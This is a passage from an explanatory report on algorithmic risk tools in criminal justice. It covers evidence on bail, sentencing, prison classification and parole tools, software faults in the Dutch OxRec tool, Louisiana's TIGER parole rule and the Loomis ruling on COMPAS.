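To find out why some judges did better than others, the researchers collected details from case reports that the tool did not use, such as where the person lived and whether the offence had aggravating circumstances. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were significantly less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.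 The sample was only 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative. The comparison does show that a court can't judge overrides by counting them, because a high override rate from one of the better judges would be an asset.

### Why the gains did not appear

Kleinberg's simulation assumes that courts follow the model, but courts in Kentucky and Virginia did not follow their tools. Simulations in which Virginia courts do follow theirs also show less incarceration. If every low-risk defendant had received no time, the incarceration rate would have been 19 percentage points lower. Under a milder rule that replaced jail with no time and prison with 12 months in jail, it would have been 7 points lower. But Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so diverting more people would probably have meant slightly more crime.

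Whether judges follow the tools is only part of the explanation, because the simulated models also pursue a narrower goal than judges do. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research overstated judges' errors, since a judge who deliberately spares a 19-year-old looks the same in the data as one who failed to see the risk. They expect judges to show similar leniency in bail decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem, because the law where they studied it let judges consider only whether a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Their result also held when they accounted for judges caring about a defendant's job or marriage. The objection is therefore stronger for sentencing than for bail.

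Judges also face lopsided incentives, because voters notice when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely notice when a harmless one sits in jail. Kentucky elects its judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. Predictions don't change these incentives, which is why Albright's finding about recommendations matters. Agency officials may respond to recommendations even more strongly than judges do. Albright's 2025 revision cites David Hausman's finding that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency stopped recommending release, although the agency changed its predictions at the same time.

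The length of hearings may also matter. Bail hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), so judges have little time to weigh a score against the facts of a case.

### The pooled evidence and how to read it

In 2019 Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of courts and agencies that had adopted risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, where a ratio below 1 means the outcome became less likely. For example, these ratios would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39% and a reoffending rate of 40% to about 36%.

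The effect on incarceration would be substantial if it were real, but Viljoen's team rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and called the evidence weak overall. States often adopt a tool as part of a larger reform, so a simple comparison mixes the tool's effect with the effects of the other changes. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state adopted a risk tool, but Stevenson and Doleac point out that the state also overhauled its bail system and that reform-minded governors had appointed the judges. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles in 2024 and found little evidence that tools widened or narrowed racial gaps, though few of those studies were good. The Dane County trial and the Virginia study used stronger designs, and both found almost no overall effect.

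The tools failed to achieve what the legislatures wanted. Prison numbers did not fall in Virginia, and Kentucky's rise in releases did not last. But neither legislature made the score binding. Sentencing law commonly follows what the scholar Norval Morris called limiting retributivism, in which the seriousness of the crime sets the maximum punishment and the judge may consider risk, among other things, when choosing a sentence below it. On that view, a Virginia judge who gave a young man less time than his score indicated had used the tool as the law intended.

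This defence applies to leniency towards the young, but not to longer sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same score and guidelines. It is also weak at bail hearings, where risk is the main lawful consideration and most of the judges in Angelova's study made worse decisions when they departed from the tool. It does not help a legislature that wants fewer people in jail either, because the effect of an advisory score depends on each judge's preferences.

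Kentucky later tried automatically releasing people without bail after some low-level arrests, instead of leaving the decision to judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this cut total hours in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rate of rearrest before trial rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

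## Studies inside prisons of security levels, parole and behaviour

Courts use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to jail or prison, and prison staff use them to decide how that person lives inside. In California, people at the two lower security levels generally live in dormitories and need little supervision, while those at the two higher levels live in cells under constant supervision, according to San Quentin News' *Recent State Study Criticizes Offender Classification Practice*. The level also affects a prisoner's neighbours and the courses and jobs open to him. These conditions can change how he behaves, so a custody score may influence the outcome it is meant to predict.

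### California's randomised test of a custody score

In the late 1990s, California assigned about three-quarters of its prisoners to security levels by points, and staff used special rules to assign the rest. A score of 28 to 51 meant Level III, and 52 or more meant Level IV, the highest. Statisticians at the University of California, Los Angeles, revised the points list by adding gang activity, giving more weight to age, and dropping items such as marital status that had no link to conduct in prison.

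The prison department then tested the two lists against each other. For six months from November 1998, it assigned new prisoners to one of the lists by whether their identification number was odd or even, and recorded their misconduct for 24 months. *Conducting a Randomized Field Experiment for the California Department of Corrections* (Berk, 2004) gives results for 9,656 people under the old list and 9,662 under the new one. The table leaves out the few kinds of facility outside the four levels.

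| Level | Share placed there, old list | Share placed there, new list | Share with misconduct, old list | Share with misconduct, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 34% | 26% | 34% | 29% |
| II | 30% | 32% | 33% | 30% |
| III | 13% | 21% | 48% | 53% |
| IV | 5% | 4% | 52% | 50% |

The new list better distinguished prisoners who misbehaved from those who didn't. Among people at the same security level, a score 20 points higher went with 5.6 times the odds of misconduct under the new list and 3.2 times under the old one. *Randomized Experiment Testing Inmate Classification Systems* (Berk, Ladd and colleagues, 2003) reports that the improvement was clearest for serious misconduct.

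But the new list's better sorting did not reduce misconduct. Combining the table's columns gives a rate of about 37% under both lists. The new list sent more of the difficult prisoners to Level III instead of Level I, so more of the misconduct happened there. That may still help, since a fight can be harder to stop in a dormitory with few officers. It also costs money, and Berk warned that the state might end up with too many Level I beds and too few at Level III.

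Berk found that Level IV itself suppressed misconduct. For a man with 52 points, his regression for the new list implies an 84% chance of misconduct in Level III and a 25% chance in Level IV. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate doesn't come from the random assignment. Few people with such high scores lived at lower levels, so the estimate depends on extending a trend.

A later study did not find the effect. Tahamont (2019), in *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports*, compared people just above and below each cut-off among roughly 60,000 California prisoners, and accounted for cases where staff had departed from the score. Placement in Level IV made no detectable difference to misconduct reports. People placed in Level II were about 11 percentage points more likely to receive a misconduct report than similar people in Level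 III, almost entirely for minor offences such as gambling and bartering.

Tahamont could not tell whether people in Level II actually broke more rules. Dormitories offer more chances to gamble but have fewer officers to notice it, and officers at different security levels may differ in what they report. A misconduct record therefore depends on the prison as well as on the person's behaviour.

### Similar men in different prisons

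The California experiment also sent similar men to different security levels by chance. The old list placed 561 men in Level I and the new list placed them in Level III. Staff followed whichever list a man's number selected, so 264 went to Level III, which was stricter and more expensive, and 297 went to Level I. Scott Camp and Gerald Gaes analysed their records in 2005. As Tahamont reports, about 60% of the men in each group committed some misconduct within two years, and those in Level I were no more likely to commit serious misconduct.

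Tahamont notes that these men were unusual, because the new list moved most people by no more than one level. The result is therefore weak evidence about a typical prisoner near a cut-off.

Gaes and Camp (2009), in *Unintended Consequences*, followed the men after release. Those who had served their time in Level III returned to prison at a rate more than 30% higher than those in Level I. The men's scores were alike, so the comparison shows that the placement mattered. Gaes and Camp blame housing high-risk men together, but the two levels also differed in their rules and routines, so the comparison doesn't prove that other prisoners were the cause.

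Federal data support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In the 1980s federal prisons scored each new prisoner on seven items, and a prisoner with 7 points usually went to low security while one with 6 went to minimum. Daily life in low security was considerably more restricted. In a 1991 survey, 2.5% of low-security prisoners had been allowed temporary leave, compared with 14% in minimum security. Chen and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, studied 948 people released in the first half of 1987 and found that scoring just above this cut-off roughly doubled the rate of rearrest over three years.

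After adjustment for factors such as education, earlier convictions and work, the increase in rearrests shrank to about 50% and could have been due to chance. Another check covered 211 people who had scores but lived in prison medical facilities, where the score did not determine their conditions. Their rearrests did not jump at the cut-off, which suggests that the conditions caused the jump elsewhere. *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), the published version of the study, concludes only that people in higher security were no less likely to reoffend and, if anything, more likely.

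The California result deserves more weight, because random assignment produced it. Neither study supports the idea that harsher conditions deter people from reoffending.

### Scores that help bring about what they predict

If a stricter prison makes people more likely to reoffend, a risk score can look accurate even if it contains no information. Suppose 200 men each have a 40% chance of returning to prison if they serve their time in low security. A score labels 100 of them high risk at random, and staff send those men to high security, which raises their chance of returning to 52%. About 52 of the men labelled high risk then return, compared with about 40 of those labelled low risk.

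The score predicted reoffending in these results with an AUC of 0.56, close to the 0.58 of Virginia's sentencing tool. The AUC would be the same if the score had correctly identified riskier men and the prison had no effect. No accuracy test on these records can distinguish that explanation from an effect of the prison itself, however many men it includes.

Randomly moving some of the high-risk men to low security could show whether the prison caused the difference or the men were riskier. Of 50 men moved, about 20 would return if the prison caused the difference, and about 26 if the men were riskier. A group this small could not reliably separate the two explanations, but a few thousand men would be enough.

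With misconduct, the error can go in the opposite direction. If Berk's estimate for Level IV is right, then of 100 men with 52 points, 84 would break rules in Level III but only 25 do in Level IV. An accuracy check would count the other 75 as false alarms, although the prison had prevented misconduct by most of them. A developer who retrained the tool on those records could conclude that high scorers were fairly safe and lower their scores, which would move them to lower security levels, where more of them would break rules.

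Placement can also change a prisoner's score. San Quentin News reports that California adjusts each score every year, adding points for misconduct and subtracting them for good behaviour. According to Tahamont's figures, a man near the line between Levels II and III is more likely to receive a misconduct report if he goes to Level II, so any points he gains from that report partly reflect where staff put him. The same problem affects PATTERN, which counts misconduct reports from prisons with very different conditions.

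### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

A parole board decides whether to release a person from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identified one board that uses advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's. The state commissioned the system after people on parole killed several people, including two police officers, in 2008 and 2009. The system forecasts whether each prisoner will be arrested for violence, arrested for something else, or not arrested, and rates the forecast's reliability as low, medium or high.

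Richard Berk, who had worked on the California experiment, also built and evaluated this system. In the second half of 2012, some forecasts were ready before the hearing and others arrived too late, for reasons that seemed mostly unrelated to the prisoner. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared these two groups among 14,283 people at their first parole hearing. The board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one, though people convicted of violence were more common in the group with forecasts.

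The forecasts mattered most for people serving sentences for nonviolent crimes. When the system gave highly reliable forecasts of violence for these people, the board released 39% of those whose forecasts it had seen and 54% of those whose forecasts it had not. For people serving time for violence, the figures were 41% and 40%. Berk suggests that the forecasts often repeated what was in the file, and the board already had several risk scores and each person's prison record.

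Berk compared later arrests among people released before and after forecasts became routine, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of an arrest for violence, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of an arrest for another crime fell by 19%. Given the rates just before the change, this means arrests for violence fell from about 3% of parolees to 2%, and other arrests from about 31% to 27%.

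These are better results than most courts got from their tools, but the study's design is weaker than the one in Dane County. The estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed around the end of 2012. Berk (2017), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism*, mentions that a reviewer raised one such change, a reform called the Justice Reinvestment Initiative. Board members had also been trained to use forecasts, and Berk thinks this may have made them read the ordinary files more carefully, so part of the gain might have come from the training.

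Researchers have also used forecasts to evaluate decisions that a parole board made without them. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* trained a model on people whom New York's board released between 2012 and 2015, to estimate the harm of refusing parole to low-risk prisoners. Like the bail simulations, this approach has to assume that the people the board refused would have behaved like similar people it released.

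### Losing the chance of early release

Parole also affects behaviour before the hearing, because prisoners who hope for early release have a reason to impress the board. Georgia removed much of that hope for people convicted after 1997 of certain crimes, mostly robbery and assault, by requiring them to serve at least 90% of their sentences. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) compared them with other prisoners before and after the change.

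Average time served hardly moved, rising by about two months relative to other prisoners, because most people convicted of these crimes were already serving close to 90%. The rule mainly took away the possibility that an individual might get out much sooner. The main results, all relative to other prisoners, were as follows:

| Outcome | Average for all prisoners | Change after the rule |
|---|---|---|
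| Returned to prison within three years | 22% | +5 to +7 points |
| Programmes completed per year | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Disciplinary infractions per year, leaving out the 2% of prisoners with most | 0.77 | +0.10 |

The result on returns to prison is the strongest, because it appeared in the first year of the rule and held up when Kuziemko changed the comparison group. The result on programmes is less certain, because prisons were getting better at recording completions during the same years and the estimate was unstable when Kuziemko allowed the two groups to follow different trends. The rise in infractions was statistically significant only when she left out the prisoners with the most infractions.

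Kuziemko also found that Georgia's board had some ability to judge risk. In 1981 the state relieved crowding by releasing hundreds of people before the dates the board had recommended. Among people who had served the same amount of time, those with later recommended dates were more likely to return to prison.

A risk score can remove hope of early release, as a fixed sentence does. Where early release depends on a risk category, as parole eligibility does in Louisiana, a prisoner whose static factors keep him out of the favourable category has no early release to work towards. On the Georgia evidence, he would probably take fewer courses and be more likely to return to prison. If he did return, an accuracy check would count that as a correct prediction. Dynamic factors reduce this risk only if a prisoner can earn enough points to change category.

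### Michigan's pilot

Michigan has begun piloting a continuously updated custody score. The state worked with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prison systems. When Cartwright reported on the tool in November, the state had not explained which data the tool uses, whether staff can override it or how the state will check it for bias. The state did not call the tool AI in its announcement, although Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI.

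The department first said that the tool would make predictions of violence about 30% more accurate, but didn't explain how it got that figure. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026), published in December after the pilot began, reports that the department's goal is to reduce the risk of violence by 30%. These claims differ because better predictions may not reduce violence. California's new list predicted misconduct better, but total misconduct stayed about the same.

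Even the first claim, of a 30% improvement, could mean several things. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners will attack someone, and the 100 prisoners with the highest scores on the current list include 20 of them. If the improvement means finding 30% more attackers, the new tool's top 100 includes 26. It still misses 24 attackers, and 74 of the 100 people it flags would not have attacked anyone.

Comparing violence before and after the pilot would not isolate the pilot's effect, because Michigan is changing much else. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *MDOC Launches 'Safe Prisons Initiative' to Improve Safety and Security* (2026) lists classification alongside measures on contraband, programmes, training and recruitment. The department also plans 870 more high-security beds (*MDOC Adding Hundreds of New High-Security Beds to Increase Prison Safety*, 2026) and is moving programme staff to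 higher security levels (*MDOC Prioritizes Prisoner Behavior Through New Evidence Based Programming Strategies*, 2026). Any of these other changes could raise or lower the number of assaults.

In a sound evaluation, researchers would score every prisoner in the pilot with both the old and new tools before anyone moves. Where the tools disagree, a random draw would decide which one sets the prisoner's security level. Researchers would then compare total violence in the two groups rather than violence at each level, which will change simply because different people live there. They would also follow both groups after release, because the men in California's Level III behaved much like those in Level I while inside and differed only later.

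Randomly assigning individuals has one weakness here, because moving a violent man affects everyone in the unit he leaves and the unit he joins, including people in the other study group. Michigan could avoid much of this by randomly choosing the order in which whole prisons adopt the tool, but with only 26 prisons, clear results would take longer.

The pilot may also be too small to detect an effect on assaults. CBS News reported 355 assaults on prison employees and 527 on prisoners in Michigan in 2025, a combined rate of about 2.8 for every 100 prisoners. If 4,000 men were split evenly between the two tools, each group would commit about 55 assaults in a year. A 30% reduction would leave about 39 in the group using the new tool, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. California enrolled about 20,000 people and measured all misconduct, which is far more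 common than assault. State law there allowed the department to run pilot studies on up to 10% of its prisoners. Staff told each new prisoner about the experiment, though Berk acknowledges that prisoners had little choice about taking part.

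## Inspections and press investigations of tools in use

Researchers usually test a risk tool as its developers designed it. Prisons and probation offices may be running something different because a programmer has miscopied a number, a staff member has entered a false answer or a legislature has given the score a new purpose. Inspectors, reporters and, in one case, a prisoner have found such faults in tools in use, sometimes after many years.

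### Software faults in OxRec

Three probation organisations in the Netherlands advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people, and their advice can influence a sentence or an early release. In 2018 they adopted OxRec, the tool that Beaudry and colleagues later found useful for ranking released prisoners in England. Staff had to complete it for every report, and did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

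In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the source code of the software used to run OxRec. It reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) that the software had never calculated risk as OxRec's developers intended.

The Dutch version has 13 items. Each answer carries a weight, and a formula turns the sum of the weights into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. The tool uses one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. A two-year risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 49% as medium, and 50% or more as high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

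The first fault was that the software used these two formulas the wrong way round. The second was that it treated anyone detained for less than six months as never detained. For that group the two faults cancelled out:

| Time in detention | Intended formula | Formula the software used | Effect of the mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not detained | Detained | Too high |
| Under six months | Detained | Detained | None |
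| Six months or more | Detained | Not detained | Too low |

A programmer who corrected only the swap would have given the middle group the wrong formula for the first time.

The third fault was that the general reoffending scale gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. OxRec's weights come from a Cox regression, in which a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. Drug problems should therefore have raised the rate by 77%, but the software raised it by 67%. A man with drug problems whose risk should have been 40% would have received about 38%, so this fault alone would rarely have changed anyone's category.

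The probation service had also dropped two items from the original tool. It left out migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of that item's weight, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records the developers used. It had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scored everyone as having none, which made the scores too low for people who did.

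### What the 21% figure means

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors ran the intended calculation and the actual one on all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers.

| Scale | Right category | Too low | Too high | Average error when too low | Average error when too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% | 4.9 points | 6.2 points |
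| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |

The widely quoted figure of 21% wrong categories, from the first row, is a share of possible combinations, not of real people, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. "Wrong" means different from the result of the intended OxRec, which itself makes many mistakes about who reoffends. Some of the difference comes from the missing items, including the one the service omitted on purpose.

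The finding that most errors were too low is uncertain. Three of the four possible answers about time in detention are for six months or more, so people detained that long probably make up about three-quarters of the simulated cases. The swap lowered their scores. But probation staff also assess suspects and convicted people who have never been detained, and the swap raised their scores. If such people make up a large share of real cases, the simulation exaggerates how often OxRec underestimated risk.

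### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Before the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, the tool's developers tested it for the service on records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated reoffending, so they scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor. The AUC was 0.68, compared with about 0.75 in Sweden. The study tested the formula on records that predated the service's software, so it could not have exposed errors in that software. The service did not repeat the validation in the following years, and its software tests were too limited to catch the faults.

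The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 items also differed from those the developers had used to set the weights. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they were paid for at least four hours of work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children.

Staff were unlikely to notice that a percentage was five points out, because they often never learn whether someone reoffends and the software did not show how much each answer had added to the score. Training also encouraged them to trust the result. A podcast for staff told them their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. If OxRec rated someone low risk and they thought medium, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was a point or two from the medium category and adjusting their judgement accordingly.

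The software displayed the score just before it asked for the officer's own verdict, and an officer who disagreed had to give reasons. Verdicts matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. Officers might have reached many of the same verdicts without OxRec, since the Dane County judge matched the tool used there in 70% of cases without seeing its printout. But some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate, and that it could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their verdict in full and were free to disagree.

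The service also uses three points lists for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the inspectors found no coding errors in them. Staff can see the points for each answer but only a risk label for the total, and the same label can mean different risks on different tools. "High" on one of these lists starts at a risk of 19.6%, compared with 50% on OxRec's general scale.

### A warning that led to no action

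In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, warned that OxRec's score for a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec had no item on ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The responsible minister said that the score reflected social and economic status, but neither reply ruled out that it also reflected ethnicity.

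The claim that the item has little effect is a poor defence of keeping it, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepts such inputs only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the prediction. The institute regards both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. In the five years after the warning, the service neither measured possible discrimination nor tested OxRec without these items. It had also not carried out the privacy impact assessments that European data protection law requires for all four tools. The inspectors consider OxRec a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, although the service did not think it was AI.

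Van Bruggen, a new state secretary for justice, partly defended the two items when answering a member of parliament in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), saying that both are statistically linked to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The service will remove them only if its own review finds that they lead to unjustified differences in treatment.

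### From the inspectors' findings to the pause

The inspectors told the probation organisations about the faults in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. In mid-December its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still listed the tool as in use and claimed that there was always meaningful human intervention. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's findings became public. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause.

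In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), another set of answers to parliament, Van Bruggen explained that the pause was delayed because it affected so many staff, who first needed new working arrangements. During the pause, staff assess risk without OxRec, with safeguards such as a check by a second colleague. The need for new arrangements was a reason to prepare the pause carefully, but the service could have told judges about the faults in the meantime.

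The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, according to the government's formal response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The service has promised to check all of the software before then. The ministry describes only one of the adjustments already made, the correction of the swap. If the programmers did not correct the six-month rule at the same time, the group that had been getting the right formula began to get the wrong one.

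Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation organisation, could not rule out that the faults had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). Van Bruggen knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to a harsher punishment. But the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec result, all from the general scale, where the errors were largest.

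The ministry argues that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed any advice, because each report rests on a human judgement that can't be reconstructed. That is true of an individual report, but a pattern could still show up across many. The inspectors say the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so it probably still has the answers that staff entered. It could use them to recalculate the scores and count how many real people received the wrong category. It could also compare officers' judgements of people whose risk the software had overestimated with their judgements of similar people whom it had scored correctly. A consistent difference would suggest that the errors had influenced advice. Until someone does this, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

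### Louisiana's parole rule

In Louisiana the problem was the decision that the law tied to the score. TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) came out of a federal effort to help states reduce their prison populations. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it about a decade ago with a $1.75 million grant. It was meant to help staff identify the people most likely to return to prison and give them the most counselling, therapy and job training. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that it was not meant as a punitive tool for keeping people in prison.

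Starting in 2018, the parole board considered the TIGER score alongside other evidence. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only people rated low risk can have a parole hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population.

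Most of TIGER's inputs describe a person's life before the current sentence, including work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. None of them records what the person has done in prison to change. This mattered less when staff used the score to allocate programmes, because they needed only an estimate of who was most at risk. When the score is a condition of parole, a prisoner cannot become eligible by completing the programmes it was meant to direct him to.

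Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, enrolled in drug treatment and learned a trade. Two months before his parole hearing, officials told him that his moderate rating made him ineligible. One likely reason for the rating was an earlier parole violation, for drinking and breaking a curfew. In 2021 the board unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record, after his warden praised his efforts. Allen has not violated his parole in nearly four years. His case does not show that TIGER's ratings are wrong, since most people rated moderate may never reoffend, but the old system let the board look for such people.

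Ignoring conduct in prison probably also makes a tool less accurate, since PATTERN's scores predicted reoffending better after reassessment in prison. ProPublica's list of TIGER's inputs includes age at first arrest but not current age, which carries heavy weight in PATTERN.

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, made its supporters' two main arguments to a committee, saying that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release and that the rule would make the system more efficient. ProPublica replies that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016, but this does not settle the matter, because a board that hears fewer cases could still have a longer queue. If the aim was to put the best candidates first, though, the board could have used the scores to order the queue without excluding anyone.

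The second argument is public safety. Governor Jeff Landry blamed violent crime on lenient sentences and ineffective rehabilitation programmes, and called the "revolving door" an insult to victims. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, also expects the changes to make the public safer. Keeping someone in prison prevents him from committing crimes outside while he is there. But reoffending had fallen over the previous decade, according to the state's own figures, and prisoners in Georgia who lost the prospect of early release returned to prison more often.

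The number of people paroled fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The risk rule was one of several causes. The legislature also began requiring a unanimous board vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, and Landry appointed five of the board's seven members. The board said it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between 1 August and 13 December, or about 16 a month. Even if all of those people would have won parole, the cancellations would explain only about 16 of the 26 fewer releases a month, though the count excludes people who never received a hearing date because of their score. The state also abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024, but this can hardly have affected the first few months.

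Louisiana later lifted the low-risk requirement for prisoners who are to be deported. They are no less likely to reoffend than others with the same score, but if they do, it will probably be in another country. The exemption fits a policy of protecting Louisiana's residents, but not Landry's argument that early release insults victims.

### Wrong records, wrong answers and overrides

PATTERN had coding errors too, but they were found much sooner. Federal prisons began using the tool in January 2020, and the Justice Department disclosed discrepancies in its data and scoring in December 2021. In January 2022, National Public Radio reported that about 14,000 people had been in the wrong risk category. Since the category affects whether prisoners can use their time credits, such an error could delay someone's release. The First Step Act requires a yearly review of the tool, which gave outside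 researchers a reason to examine the records, while no law had required the Dutch probation service to conduct such a review.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), law professor Rebecca Wexler describes how New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez in 2016 despite an excellent prison record. His COMPAS form wrongly recorded that he had notable disciplinary problems. Rodriguez found the mistake and compared his form with those of other prisoners to work out how much it affected his score. He could not prove the effect because COMPAS's developer treats the weights as a trade secret. The board paroled him the following year.

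Canada's federal prison service assigns new prisoners a security level using the Custody Rating Scale, a points-based tool that staff can override. In *Systemic Barriers* (2022), the Auditor General of Canada reported that Indigenous and Black men were placed in maximum security at about twice the rate of other men. Of the women the scale had placed in minimum security, staff moved as many as half of those who were Indigenous to a higher level, compared with about a quarter of the others. The Auditor General had raised similar problems in audits between 2015 and 2017, and in 2018 the Supreme Court criticised the service over other tools in *Ewert v. Canada*.

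The Canadian findings complicate the usual remedy for a rigid tool, which is to let staff override it. Louisiana's board cannot look beyond a prisoner's score, and restoring its discretion would help men like Alexander. Canadian staff have that discretion, and on average they used it more harshly against Indigenous women. They may sometimes have had good reasons that the scale did not record, but such a large gap needs an explanation.

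### What a follow-up study could have caught

| Case | Fault | Time to discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec | Swapped formulas and a wrong weight | About seven years | Government inspectors |
| PATTERN | Coding and scoring errors | Under two years | Researchers on the yearly review |
| Rodriguez | One false answer | Found after parole was refused | The prisoner |
| TIGER | Use as the sole test for parole | Known from the start | A creator and reporters objected |
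| Canada | Unequal placements and overrides | Years, with repeated audits | Government auditors |

A follow-up study could have caught OxRec's swapped formulas, but only if it had used the scores that staff saw. Many studies, including the 2024 review of PATTERN, recalculate scores from old records, which tests the rule but not the software. The study would also have had to check detained people separately from the rest. Suppose the software gives a 40% risk to 1,000 people who were detained and 1,000 who were not, whose true rates are 45% and 35%. It predicts 800 reoffenders, and 800 people reoffend, so the scores look perfectly calibrated overall even though they are too low for the detained group and too high for the other.

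No study of this kind could have found Rodriguez's wrong answer among thousands of correct ones. Nor could it have identified the problem with TIGER's use, which was the legislature's decision to make the score a condition of parole. It could only measure how well the score ranks people and whether adding prison conduct improves the ranking. Finding the Canadian gap required access to the overrides as well as the scores. The Dutch training podcast and the missing privacy assessments were also internal, and inspectors found them because the service had to give them access.

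Anyone could have found OxRec's main fault, however, by recalculating a few cases by hand. Its developers had published every weight and formula, and the software's result was never exactly right. Staff put OxRec's results in the report that went to the suspect or convicted person, so a defence lawyer who knew the client's answers could have done the same calculation. Rodriguez had no way to do this, because nobody outside the company could recalculate a COMPAS score.

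## Court rulings and regulations on scoring prisoners

Eric Loomis, another man with a COMPAS score, challenged the secrecy of its formula in court and lost. Canadian law gives prisoners a stronger claim because it requires the prison service to check that its tools work. The European Union has rules for AI that predicts crime, but European regulators and scholars disagree about whether a simple risk formula counts as AI.

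### The secret formula in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

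In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis's main argument was about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Due process entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check a score without knowing how the formula weighted each fact. He relied on earlier cases in which judges had used reports the defendant had never seen.

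The court replied that Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any of them or argued that other facts made the score misleading. Those options would help someone with a false answer on the form, as Rodriguez had, but not someone whose correct answers went through faulty software, as happened with OxRec, because finding that kind of error requires the weights.

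Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but thought that a judge could weigh it with other evidence. It cited the state corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took sex into account. The court accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, and noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

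### Limits and written warnings

The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing but restricted its use. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

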